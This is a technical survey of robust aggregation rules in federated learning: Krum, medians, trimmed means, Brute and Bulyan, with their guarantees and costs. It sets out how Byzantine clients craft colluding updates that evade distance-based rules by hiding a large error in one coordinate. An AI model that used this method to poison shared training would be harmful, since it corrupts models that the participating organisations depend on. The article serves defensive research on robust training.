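# Bulyan and repeated robust aggregation in federated learning: guarantees, costs and comparison with single-pass rules

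## Federated learning and the problem of malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many people or organisations who hold them. A central server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own records and returns a list of proposed changes. The server then merges these lists into a new model, usually by averaging them. Averaging works well until a participant is faulty or hostile, because a single bad list can move the average to any value.

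Since 2017, researchers have proposed several replacements for the average that tolerate a limited number of bad participants. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) devised one of these, Bulyan, in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, after showing that an attacker could still ruin training under the replacements then available. Bulyan repeatedly applies one of those simpler rules to select a set of submissions, then averages the central values of that set separately for each model parameter.

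### A training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, where users' photographs and typed words make good training data but are often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. They called the participating devices clients. A client's update is what it sends back.

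*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides the training round that most systems use into five steps. The server first selects some clients. Phones, for instance, may qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model, and each computes an update from its own data. The server then aggregates the updates, perhaps without waiting for the slowest clients, and uses the result to change the model. It repeats these steps until the engineer in charge is satisfied.

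In what follows, n is the number of clients whose updates the server aggregates and d is the number of parameters in the model, so an update is a vector of d numbers. In the experiments of El Mhamdi and colleagues, d was about 80,000 for a network that classifies handwritten digits and a million for one that classifies small photographs. Current models can be far larger. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes federated training of language models with up to 70 billion parameters across three US national laboratories.

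### Gradients and locally trained updates

Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower a cost, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the cost is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. Bulyan comes from work on data centres, where each client (the older papers write "worker") computes one gradient at the current model and sends it off. If x_t is the model in round t, V_1 to V_n are the gradients and F is the aggregation rule, the server computes

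x_{t+1} = x_t − γ_t · F(V_1, …, V_n)

where γ_t, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Phones cannot exchange messages at that pace. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less and expected each phone to join only a few rounds a day, so they had clients do more computation between messages. In Federated Averaging, their method, each client takes many steps of gradient descent on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models, weighting each client by its number of examples. A client with 600 examples that works through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps before it sends anything. The method needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many rounds as sending gradients did. Hospitals work the same way. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) defines a hospital's update as the model after local training minus the model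 the server sent out.

The two schemes are equivalent when each client takes one step on all its data. With more steps they differ, because the client computes its later gradients at models the server never sent. Bulyan's proofs concern the data-centre case, in which every honest update is an unbiased estimate of the same gradient, so extending them to locally trained updates requires further argument.

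Avent and colleagues compare the data centre with two kinds of federation, one of organisations and one of phones:

| | Data centre | Organisations | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of clients | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Data | The operator can shuffle and balance them across clients | Stay where they arose, and differ between clients | Stay where they arose, and differ between clients |
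| Participation | Can be every round | Can be every round | Often only once per training task |
| Identity | The server can address each client by name | The server can address each client by name | No client identifiers |
| Usual bottleneck | Computation | Computation or communication | Communication |

Deployments sit at both ends of this range. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Japanese model for Google's phone keyboard took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones computing gradients in each round. Google has since built a successor in which phones upload encrypted data and secure server hardware trains the model. A dishonest phone can presumably still falsify its data, but it no longer computes the update itself. The national laboratories still exchange model weights, and in one project that Kotevska and colleagues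 describe, four supercomputers fine-tuned a language model in eight rounds. Medical collaborations are even smaller. Malkani points out that the seven in FLamby, a benchmark built from real health data, have two to six institutions each.

### How one client controls an average

Suppose four clients train a model with a single parameter, and the server averages the values they send. Three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fourth is also honest and sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If it wants the average to be −10, it can send −43, which brings the sum to −40. To get 500, it would send 1,997. If the server took the median instead, the result with −43 would be 0.9.

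Nothing changes with more parameters, as the attacker can do the same sum for each one and so choose the whole vector. Weights do not help either. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. Let the server compute any fixed combination λ_1V_1 + … + λ_nV_n in which no weight is zero, and let U be the vector that the attacker would like to see. The attacker, as client n, sends

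V_n = (U − λ_1V_1 − … − λ_{n−1}V_{n−1}) / λ_n

and the result is exactly U. A small weight only means that the attacker must send larger numbers. The smallest centre in one of Malkani's data sets, a collection of skin images from six centres, holds 1.9% of the training data, so it would have to scale its numbers up about 53-fold, and plain averaging contains nothing to stop it.

The attacker needs to know what the other clients sent only if it wants to move the average to an exact value. It can do damage without that knowledge, since blindly sending −4,000 in the example above would still drag the average to about −999. Blanchard and colleagues concede that setting the attacker's weight to zero would work, but the server would first need a way to tell which client is the attacker. This is easy in the example, where there is one parameter and −43 stands out next to three numbers close to 1.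 Identifying the attacker becomes most of the problem when the model has a million parameters, honest updates disagree among themselves, and the attacker knows the server's rule.

### The Byzantine threat model

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. It covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed data samples, and Malkani's list for hospitals includes hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and mislabelled images.

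An aggregation rule is set to tolerate a number of Byzantine clients, f. The operator chooses f in advance, and the actual number of attackers may differ. El Mhamdi and colleagues ran one experiment with 39 clients, f set to 9 and no attackers to measure how much this precaution slows training.

Their attacker is a single entity that controls f of the n clients. It can read the data and code of the server and every client, as well as every message between them. In each round, it chooses its f updates after seeing the n − f honest ones. It cannot alter the server or the honest clients, impersonate another client or delay anyone's messages, so it can influence training only through the content of the updates it submits. Like Blanchard and colleagues before them, they assume that the server is reliable and that it counts a client's update as a vector of zeros if the client sends nothing.

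Few real attackers know this much, but the model assumes they do because a defence that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones. These include attackers who can only tamper with training data, since false data reach the server as a false update. Avent and colleagues make this argument, but they also suspect that the model is too strong where data tampering is the only realistic threat, and that a defence designed for that case could do better.

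How well the model fits depends on the federation. A compromised hospital takes part in every round and can adapt its attack as training goes on, whereas a single phone among hundreds of millions may take part only once. The assumption that clients cannot impersonate others is reasonable when the server knows each client by name, but much less so for phones. One person may be able to enrol many fake clients (a Sybil attack), and choosing f then becomes guesswork.

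Backdoor attacks fall largely outside the Byzantine threat model used in this literature, in which the attacker tries to make the trained model perform badly overall. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to perform well except on chosen inputs, for example by labelling green cars as birds. Avent and colleagues report that defences against Byzantine attacks often fail against backdoors.

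### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients send different vectors, so the server can't simply take the one sent by the majority. The vectors differ because computing the exact gradient would require going through the whole data set at every step, so each client instead computes a gradient on a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The result is a stochastic gradient, which is right on average but off by a random amount each time. In the experiments of El Mhamdi and colleagues, a typical mini-batch held 83 or 128 images.

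The variance of the honest updates measures how far they scatter. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the expected squared distance between a stochastic gradient and the true one, summed over all d coordinates, is at most σ². Blanchard and colleagues write dσ² for the same total, so their σ is the typical error in one coordinate, and comparing formulas from the two papers requires converting σ. Larger mini-batches reduce the scatter, but the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many images per batch.

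Variation among honest updates makes malicious ones harder to detect. If honest values for some parameter range from 0.8 to 1.2, a malicious 1.2 is indistinguishable from an honest one, and an attacker who knows the honest updates can match their size and spread. No aggregation rule can eliminate this freedom, but a good one keeps it in proportion to the variation among honest updates.

All this assumes that the clients' data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every client draws its examples independently from one distribution. An operator can arrange this in a data centre by shuffling the data. Each client's gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the overall gradient, and the average of many such estimates is close to it. Federated data are rarely i.i.d. Each phone, for example, holds what its owner types. In the project with four supercomputers, the researchers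 split a chemistry data set by speciality, with reaction chemistry at one site and property prediction at another, to imitate how real institutions differ. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data. In the skin-image collection, the largest centre has 9,930 training images and the smallest has 351.

Honest updates also differ because clients hold different kinds of data, and larger mini-batches do not reduce this difference. A hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual update in every round, however accurately it computes that update. The server may be unable to tell it from an attack, and a rule that discards outliers may exclude the only client with data of that kind.

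### Counting the work, and two kinds of repetition

Papers on aggregation state the server's work in O-notation, which describes how the work grows and ignores constant factors. Averaging is O(nd) because the server reads each of the d numbers in each of the n updates once, so doubling the number of clients doubles the work. Krum, the rule that Bulyan usually repeats, is O(n²d) for large models because the server measures the distance between every pair of updates, so doubling the number of clients quadruples the work. Thirty-nine clients form 741 pairs, and the 6,500 phones of a keyboard round would form about 21 million, each needing a pass over all d parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Bulyan with Krum is also O(n²d).

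Bulyan's iterations all take place on the server, within a single aggregation, after the updates have arrived. The terminology can obscure this. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan as an iterative method more than an aggregation rule in the ordinary sense, and it is sometimes called "multi-round". The server uses Krum to choose one update, sets it aside, and applies Krum to the rest, repeating this until it has chosen n − 2f updates. Each application of Krum is a selection pass, which takes computing time but requires no communication with the clients. With 39 clients and f = 9, there are 21 passes per aggregation, so a run of 1,000 training rounds involves 21,000 selection passes but only 1,000 exchanges with the clients.

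Before Bulyan was published in 2018, Blanchard and colleagues had already suggested repeating Krum to choose several updates one at a time and averaging them, so as not to waste the work of all clients but one. Bulyan uses this repetition as the first half of a longer procedure and requires more clients. It needs at least 4f + 3 clients to guard against f malicious ones, which means seven hospitals to guard against a single bad one. The main questions are what advantage the repetition has over one pass of Krum or a plain median, how much computing time it adds, how many honest updates it discards, whether a small federation has enough clients for it, and when a simpler rule works just as well.

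## Krum, medians and trimmed means, 2017–2018

The rules that came before Bulyan turn n updates into one vector in a single pass. Some, like Krum, compare whole updates by the distance between them. Others, like the median, treat each parameter separately. Five clients and a model with two parameters are enough to show how they differ. Suppose that four honest clients send

A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (2, 3), D = (4, 2)

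and a Byzantine client sends E = (−10, 8). The honest average is (2.25, 1.75). The average of all five is (−0.2, 3), so one client has flipped the sign of the first coordinate.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues built Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, by combining two simpler rules. The first outputs the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It tolerates one attacker but not two. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, one attacker sends 100, and an accomplice sends 17.5, the average of all seven numbers. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server outputs 17.5. The attackers can move the output as far as they like by raising the 100. The second rule examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the most tightly clustered one. It resists collusion,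 but the number of groups grows exponentially.

Krum uses distances but ignores the remote updates. For each update V_i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and computes the score

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over those n − f − 2 neighbours

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. It then outputs the update with the lowest score. Among the seven numbers above, with f = 2, each score covers three neighbours. The accomplice's 17.5 scores about 807 and the honest 1.0 scores 0.06.

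With five clients and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The squared distance from A to C, for instance, is (1 − 2)² + (1 − 3)² = 5. All the squared distances, and the scores that follow from them, are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 5 | 10 | 170 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| B | 1 | – | 4 | 5 | 193 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 5 | 169 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 5 | – | 232 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
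| E | 170 | 193 | 169 | 232 | – | 169 + 170 = 339 |

The server outputs B, which is (2, 1).

Krum can still choose a Byzantine update. If the fifth client had sent (1.5, 1), halfway between A and B, its update would have scored 0.5 and been selected. That would do little harm, because Krum can only select an update that is close to honest ones. The proof that Krum works uses this fact, and the server never has to identify the honest clients.

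The proof also shows why n must be at least 2f + 3. At most f of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the argument needs at least one. An honest update also has f + 1 non-neighbours, at least one of which must be honest and at least as far away as any neighbour. A Byzantine neighbour is therefore no farther from an honest update than some other honest update is, and attackers cannot increase the distances between honest updates. Later variants in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) include one more update in each score and need only 2f + 1 clients.

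Krum takes O(n²(d + log n)) time, where the log n term comes from sorting the distances. The server keeps only one client's gradient and discards the other n − 1, which affect the result only by influencing which gradient is selected.

### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues also defined what a robust rule should achieve. Let g be the true gradient, G the random gradient that an honest client computes, and F the output of the rule when f clients may send anything, including vectors that depend on the honest ones. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if

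(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖^r is at most some linear combination of products E‖G‖^{r₁} · … · E‖G‖^{r_{n−1}}, where r₁ + … + r_{n−1} = r.

E is the average over the honest clients' random choice of data, while the attackers are assumed to behave in the worst possible way. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Condition (i) guarantees that, on average, the aggregate has a component along the true gradient, so a step against the aggregate tends to reduce the loss. Condition (ii) excludes rules whose output is good on average but occasionally enormous.

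Condition (i) sets a minimum for the expected aggregate's progress along g but doesn't limit its movement perpendicular to g. It is therefore weaker than papers usually describe it, as keeping the expected aggregate inside a cone of angle α around g. Blanchard and colleagues prove the stronger statement for Krum by showing that E[F] lies in a ball of radius ‖g‖ · sin α around g, where every vector is within angle α of g.

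Their proof requires honest updates to be accurate enough. With dσ² as the expected squared distance between an honest update and g, the variance condition is

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

and the angle follows from sin α = η(n, f) · √d · σ / ‖g‖. Since √d · σ is the typical length of an honest client's error, η measures how many times longer than that error the gradient must be.

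The condition is hard to meet. With 39 clients and f = 9, η is about 18.3, so the typical honest error must stay below 5.5% of the gradient's length. If the error were as long as the gradient, each client would need mini-batches about 334 times as large to meet the condition. With 57 clients and f = 27, the most Krum can tolerate with that many clients, the denominator n − 2f − 2 falls to 1 and η rises to 209.

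The first term, n − f, comes from the proof rather than from Krum itself. The proof adds up an error allowance for every honest client that Krum might select, although Krum can select only one. Krum may therefore work well in practice even when the condition is not met, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### From resilience to convergence

Blanchard and colleagues then show that gradient descent with a resilient rule drives the true gradient to zero with probability one. They assume that the cost is smooth and never negative, that the moments of honest gradients do not grow too fast, and that the variance condition holds at every model. They also assume that far from the origin the gradient points broadly outwards, so that descent leads back towards the origin. The learning rates γ_t must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1/t does.

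In round t, condition (i) makes the expected cost fall by at least γ_t(1 − sin α)‖g_t‖², up to an error proportional to γ_t². The squared learning rates have a finite sum, so the errors do too. Since the cost cannot fall below zero, the decreases must also have a finite sum. The learning rates themselves have an infinite sum, so ‖g_t‖² cannot stay above any positive value forever. A separate step shows that ‖g_t‖² converges, so its limit must be zero.

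The variance condition must eventually fail, because ‖g‖ shrinks near a point of zero gradient while the noise from mini-batches generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore read their theorem as guaranteeing that training reaches a basin where ‖g‖ ≤ η(n, f) · √d · σ and the cost function is "almost flat". Inside this basin, attackers can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, regard this as tolerable, since practitioners stop training once accuracy on held-out data begins to fall.

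Training that converges to a zero gradient can still produce a poor model, because the gradient is also zero at shallow minima of the cost function, at saddle points and on plateaus. Ordinary training has the same problem, but neural networks tend to have many minima of similar quality, so El Mhamdi and colleagues accept convergence as a reasonable goal when there is no attacker. An attacker can try to steer training toward a bad minimum.

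Resilience allows a large error in a single coordinate. If the gradient has length 1 and a million coordinates of similar size, each is about 0.001. With α = 30°, the expected aggregate may lie anywhere within 0.5 of the gradient, so it could match the gradient in every coordinate but one and be wrong there by 0.5, or 500 times the usual size of a coordinate. El Mhamdi and colleagues built their 2018 attack on errors of this kind.

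### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of keeping one, and the name refers to two algorithms. The original runs Krum repeatedly to choose m updates. Blanchard and colleagues require n − m > 2f + 2 so that even the last pass has enough updates. With 39 clients and f = 9, m can be at most 18. Their resilience proof for this version is a sketch that holds only for large n. They also proposed a faster version, which computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but they left its resilience as an open question.

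Later authors define Multi-Krum in different ways. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, describe it as several rounds of Krum, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues define it by a single set of scores, with m up to n − f − 2. In the five-client example, the single-set version averages A and B and returns (1.5, 1). It takes the same amount of computation as Krum.

Multi-Krum trains faster than Krum because averaging more independent gradients reduces noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give its speed relative to plain averaging, with no attackers, as m/n, where m is the number of gradients it averages and n is the number of clients. With 39 clients and f = 9, this ratio is 28/39, so plain averaging would need about 72 rounds where Multi-Krum needs 100. Krum's ratio could be as low as 1/39.

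They also offer a proof that the single-pass version is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient. A cone is convex, so if every chosen update lies in the correct cone, their average does too, and it is enough to check the worst of the m. But they assume that this update's score is no higher than any honest client's, which is true of the lowest-scoring update but not necessarily of the m-th. This gap may be repairable, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) have since proved robustness in a different sense in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

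### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. In the example, the sorted first coordinates are −10, 1, 2, 2, 4 and the sorted second coordinates are 1, 1, 2, 3, 8, so the result is (2, 2), which no client sent. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this rule and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the b largest and b smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. With b = 1, the trimmed mean is (1.67, 2).

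Xie and colleagues proposed the mean around the median. For each coordinate, the server finds the median and averages the n − f values nearest to it, including the median itself. In this example, the server drops only −10 and 8 and gets (2.25, 1.75), which equals the honest average. Bulyan's last step applies the same operation to a smaller set.

All three rules tolerate any number of attackers below half, so they need at least 2f + 1 clients to tolerate f attackers, two fewer than Krum. If most values are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean also needs b to be at least f, which ensures that any Byzantine value left after trimming lies within that range.

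The median and the trimmed mean offer no protection when half the clients are malicious. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four aircraft operators, two of whom collude, and found that both rules failed as completely as plain averaging. Krum, set to f = 1, survived their attack, but no theorem covers that case. With four clients, this setting scores each update by its distance to its single nearest neighbour, so two colluders who sent identical vectors would both score zero, the best possible score.

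The coordinate-wise rules are fast to compute. Sorting n values for each of d parameters takes O(nd log n) time. A selection algorithm finds the median without fully sorting the values, which reduces the time to O(nd) on average, the same order as taking the mean.

Coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means can tolerate errors scattered across clients, where every update is corrupt somewhere but only a few values are corrupt in any one coordinate. Krum cannot, because it returns one client's entire vector, including any corrupt values. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) tested this in *Phocas* with 20 clients by flipping bits in one client's value for each of the first 1,000 parameters. The trimmed mean withstood the errors and Krum did not.

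It is less clear how much of the clients' work the median uses. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count it as the equivalent of a single gradient, because it returns one value per coordinate. In a test that trained a network to recognise items of clothing, with 11 clients, f = 2 and no attackers, the median reached visibly lower accuracy than averaging, while Multi-Krum almost matched averaging. But all the clients' values help determine which one is in the middle. If the noise is normally distributed and n is large, the median is about as accurate as an average of 64% of the updates.

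Yin and colleagues' error rates help to reconcile the two views. If each client holds N data points, and constants, logarithms and the dependence on d are left aside, the errors are of order

median: (f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N

trimmed mean: (f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

The first term is the attackers' effect. The second shrinks as the total data grows, so every honest client contributes. The median has an extra 1/N term because the median of skewed gradients differs from their mean, and adding clients does not correct this. This bias could be large in the clothing test, which used mini-batches of only 5 to 50 images. For strongly convex loss functions, which have a single minimum and curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, Yin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

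Xie and colleagues proved (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for the median and the mean around the median, with variance conditions of the same form as Krum's. With 39 clients and f = 9, η is √(n − f) ≈ 5.5 for the median and √(10(n − f)) ≈ 17.3 for the mean around the median. The error bound for the trimmed mean in *Phocas* implies a factor of about 1.2 when b = f. These figures are upper bounds from different proofs, so they may not rank the rules by actual performance. In Xie and colleagues' tests with 20 clients and no attackers, the mean around the median did as well as averaging, the plain median converged slightly more slowly despite its smaller η, and Krum was among the slowest.

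### The geometric median, the medoid and Brute

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, a distant update has limited influence. In the example, the point is about (1.7, 1.7). The geometric median is a weighted average of all the updates, with more weight on nearer ones. It has no closed-form formula, but a server can get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum total distance in O(nd log³(1/ε)) time. Xie and colleagues proved it resilient for any f below n/2, with η = √(n − f) · 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is 15.6 for 39 clients and f = 9.

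The medoid is a substitute for the geometric median that is easier to compute. It is the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others, which here is B. El Mhamdi and colleagues call it GeoMed, so their results for GeoMed apply to the medoid, not the true geometric median. In the seven-client example, the collusion that defeats squared distances fails against the medoid because 1.0 has a total distance of 116.1 and the accomplice's 17.5 has 165. El Mhamdi and colleagues list the medoid among rules with a proof of resilience, but Xie and colleagues say it is not Byzantine resilient. Like Krum, it requires all pairwise distances and keeps one update.

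Brute performs the exhaustive search that Blanchard and colleagues had rejected because it required too much computation. The server examines every group of n − f updates, finds the largest distance between any two members of each, and averages the group where that distance is smallest. The example has five such groups. The four honest updates lie within 3.2 of one another, while every group containing E has two members at least 13.9 apart, so Brute returns the average of the honest updates. It needs at least 2f + 1 clients.

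El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Brute is resilient if 2f times the expected distance between two honest updates is less than (n − f) · ‖g‖. With 39 clients and f = 9, this holds whenever 0.85 · √d · σ is below ‖g‖, a much weaker condition than Krum's. The proof treats the largest distance among honest updates as if it were typical, so the true requirement is somewhat stricter.

The obstacle to using Brute is the number of groups it must examine, n!/(f!(n − f)!). With 11 clients and f = 5 there are 462 groups, and El Mhamdi and colleagues used Brute at that size in their experiments. With 57 clients and f = 27 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶, and they estimate that a single aggregation would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

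The last column of the table gives a factor for 39 clients and f = 9. The typical honest error multiplied by this factor must be less than the gradient's length.

| Rule | Clients needed | Server cost | What enters the result | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2f + 3 | O(n²d) | 1 update | 18.3 |
| Multi-Krum, single pass | 2f + 3 | O(n²d) | Up to n − f − 2 updates | 18.3 (proof has a gap) |
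| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 | O(nd) | The middle value of each coordinate | 5.5 |
| Trimmed mean, b = f | 2f + 1 | O(nd log n) | n − 2f values per coordinate | 1.2 |
| Mean around the median | 2f + 1 | O(nd) | n − f values per coordinate | 17.3 |
| Geometric median | 2f + 1 | O(nd log³(1/ε)) | All updates, nearer ones weighted more | 15.6 |
| Medoid | Disputed | O(n²d) | 1 update | None given |
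| Brute | 2f + 1 | Exponential in n when f is a fixed share of n | n − f updates | 0.85 |

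## The attack on distance-based rules in high dimensions, 2018

El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack exploits the fact that Krum's theorem allows a large error in a single coordinate. Byzantine clients submit updates that are as close to the honest updates as those are to one another, but that have a large error in one parameter. If the server selects such an update, the model can move to a region where honest training does not recover it. This does not contradict the theorem, because a useless model can also have a zero gradient.

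### Where the leeway comes from

Mini-batch noise makes two honest updates differ slightly in every parameter. Gradient descent works well despite these small errors, which sometimes help the model escape a shallow minimum. But Euclidean distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, so ten thousand small differences can produce the same distance as a single much larger one. A server that compares updates only by distance can't tell the two cases apart.

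Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and each coordinate of an honest update has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the true gradient. Two honest updates have independent errors, so their expected squared difference is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per coordinate, or 200 over all 10,000 coordinates. If the noise is normally distributed, the squared distance between two honest updates rarely differs from 200 by more than 6.

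Suppose an attacker submits the mean of the honest updates. The mean has almost no noise of its own, so its squared distance from each honest update is only about 100. If the attacker then adds γ to one coordinate (γ is not the learning rate γ_t), the squared distance rises to about 100 + γ². When γ is 10, this reaches 200, the typical squared distance between two honest updates. The attacker can therefore be wrong by 10 in a coordinate where honest clients are typically wrong by 0.1, without its update looking any worse than theirs.

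In general the leeway is about √d · σ, where σ is the honest standard deviation in one coordinate. That is 100 standard deviations in the example and would be 1,000 in a model with a million parameters. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, explain the square root with the diagonal of a cube. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, a cube has one of √3, and in d dimensions the diagonal is √d, so points that differ by at most 1 in each coordinate can be √d apart. The attacker puts a distance that is normal between honest vectors into a single coordinate.

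A shift this large can still satisfy Krum's theorem. With 39 clients and f = 9, the theorem's variance condition requires the gradient in the example to be longer than 183. A sideways error of 10 is 5.5 times the size of a typical coordinate of a gradient that long, but would turn the gradient by only 3°. In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi similarly calls the cone of acceptable directions "(extremely) wide" in high dimensions.

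### Carrying out the attack

In each training round, the attacker waits for the honest updates, averages them and picks one coordinate of the average. It then looks for the largest amount γ that it can add to that coordinate such that the server would still select the resulting vector. All f Byzantine clients submit this vector.

Reading the honest updates helps the attacker but is not essential. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the attacker can replace the mean of those updates with its own unbiased estimate of the gradient. If the 27 Byzantine clients in the example each computed an honest gradient and averaged them, the average would have a squared error of about 100/27, or 3.7, and the attacker could still set γ to 9.8.

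The attack seems to need far less computation than El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimated. They calculated that finding the harmful vector takes about 10²⁰ operations per round with 100 clients and a billion parameters, and concluded that rules like Krum may be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. Their estimate assumes a regression in d dimensions with a precision of one part in a billion, but the attacker needs only a rough value for a single number, γ. Computing all the distances between 100 updates takes about 10¹³ operations, the same order of magnitude as Krum itself, and each new trial of γ then changes only one term per distance.

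The 2018 attack works on any coordinate, but some parameters matter more than others. In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues used network pruning, which finds the weights a network can do without, to aim a sparse attack at the most sensitive parameters.

### Why identical updates gain more

Colluding clients do better than the basic calculation suggests, because a Krum score adds up distances to an update's nearest neighbours, and identical updates are at distance zero. If 27 of 57 clients are Byzantine, the most Krum can tolerate at that size, each score covers 28 neighbours. A Byzantine update's neighbours are 26 identical copies and two honest updates, so its score in the example is 2 × (100 + γ²). An honest update's 28 nearest neighbours are all honest once γ exceeds 10, and its score is about 28 × 200 = 5,600. The Byzantine score stays lower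 until γ reaches about 52, or 520 standard deviations.

The same reasoning for any n and f gives the limit

γ ≈ √d · σ · √( (n − 3) / (n − 2f − 1) )

With one attacker, the last factor is 1. With the maximum number, where n = 2f + 3, it is √f.

The medoid is more vulnerable than Krum. In the same example, it selects a Byzantine update for γ up to about 136. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a rougher approximation but find that this limit grows in the same way, as √f for Krum and as f for the medoid.

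Brute scores each group of n − f updates by the largest distance between any two of them. Every such group contains at least one honest update, so copies do not raise the limit on γ, which stays near √d · σ. When γ is below that limit, the copies replace honest updates in the selected group. With six honest clients and five Byzantine ones, the tightest group of six consists of the five copies and one honest update, and the average contains five sixths of the shift.

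### The variant for the maximum norm

A server could give large differences more weight by measuring distance with a p-norm for p above 2. The p-norm adds up the p-th powers of the coordinate differences and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean distance. An attacker's leeway in one coordinate is proportional to the p-th root of the dimension d, which approaches 1 as p grows. In the limit, the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), and the one-coordinate attack gains very little.

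El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore change the attack for this norm by adding the same amount to every coordinate. In the example with 10,000 parameters, two honest updates differ by about 0.57 in the coordinate where they differ most, while the honest mean differs from an honest update by at most about 0.4 in any coordinate. The attacker can use this gap to shift every coordinate by roughly 0.18. Together, these shifts have a Euclidean length of 18, compared with 10 for the basic one-coordinate attack.

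### The experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two image-classification datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their baseline for both was plain averaging over the honest clients alone. They use "epoch" to mean one training round.

On MNIST, 30 honest and 27 Byzantine clients trained a network with Krum or the medoid. The attack stopped after 50 rounds, but the model had not recovered under either rule by round 1,000. The learning rate had fallen only from 1 to 0.91 by then, too small a drop to prevent recovery. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the attack had pushed the model into a region of ineffective models that training could not leave.

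The CIFAR-10 experiment used 21 honest clients and 18 Byzantine ones, and the attack continued throughout training. Krum's accuracy was down 33% at round 1,000, and the medoid produced no useful model. Brute preserved its accuracy on both problems.

Bulyan withstood the attack in later tests with 30 honest and nine Byzantine clients, a small enough Byzantine share for the rule to be used. The table lists the outcomes for Krum and the medoid alongside the limits on γ calculated above, which are in multiples of √d · σ.

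| Problem | Honest + Byzantine | Initial learning rate | Limit on γ, Krum | Limit on γ, medoid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 + 27 | 1 | 5.2 | 13.6 | Neither recovered after the attack |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 + 18 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 | Krum lost 33%, medoid useless |
| CIFAR-10 | 21 + 18 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 9.4 | Neither learned |
| MNIST | 30 + 9 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | Both failed |
| MNIST | 30 + 9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | Both withstood the attack but trained slowly |
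| CIFAR-10 | 30 + 9 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.7 | The attack harmed both |

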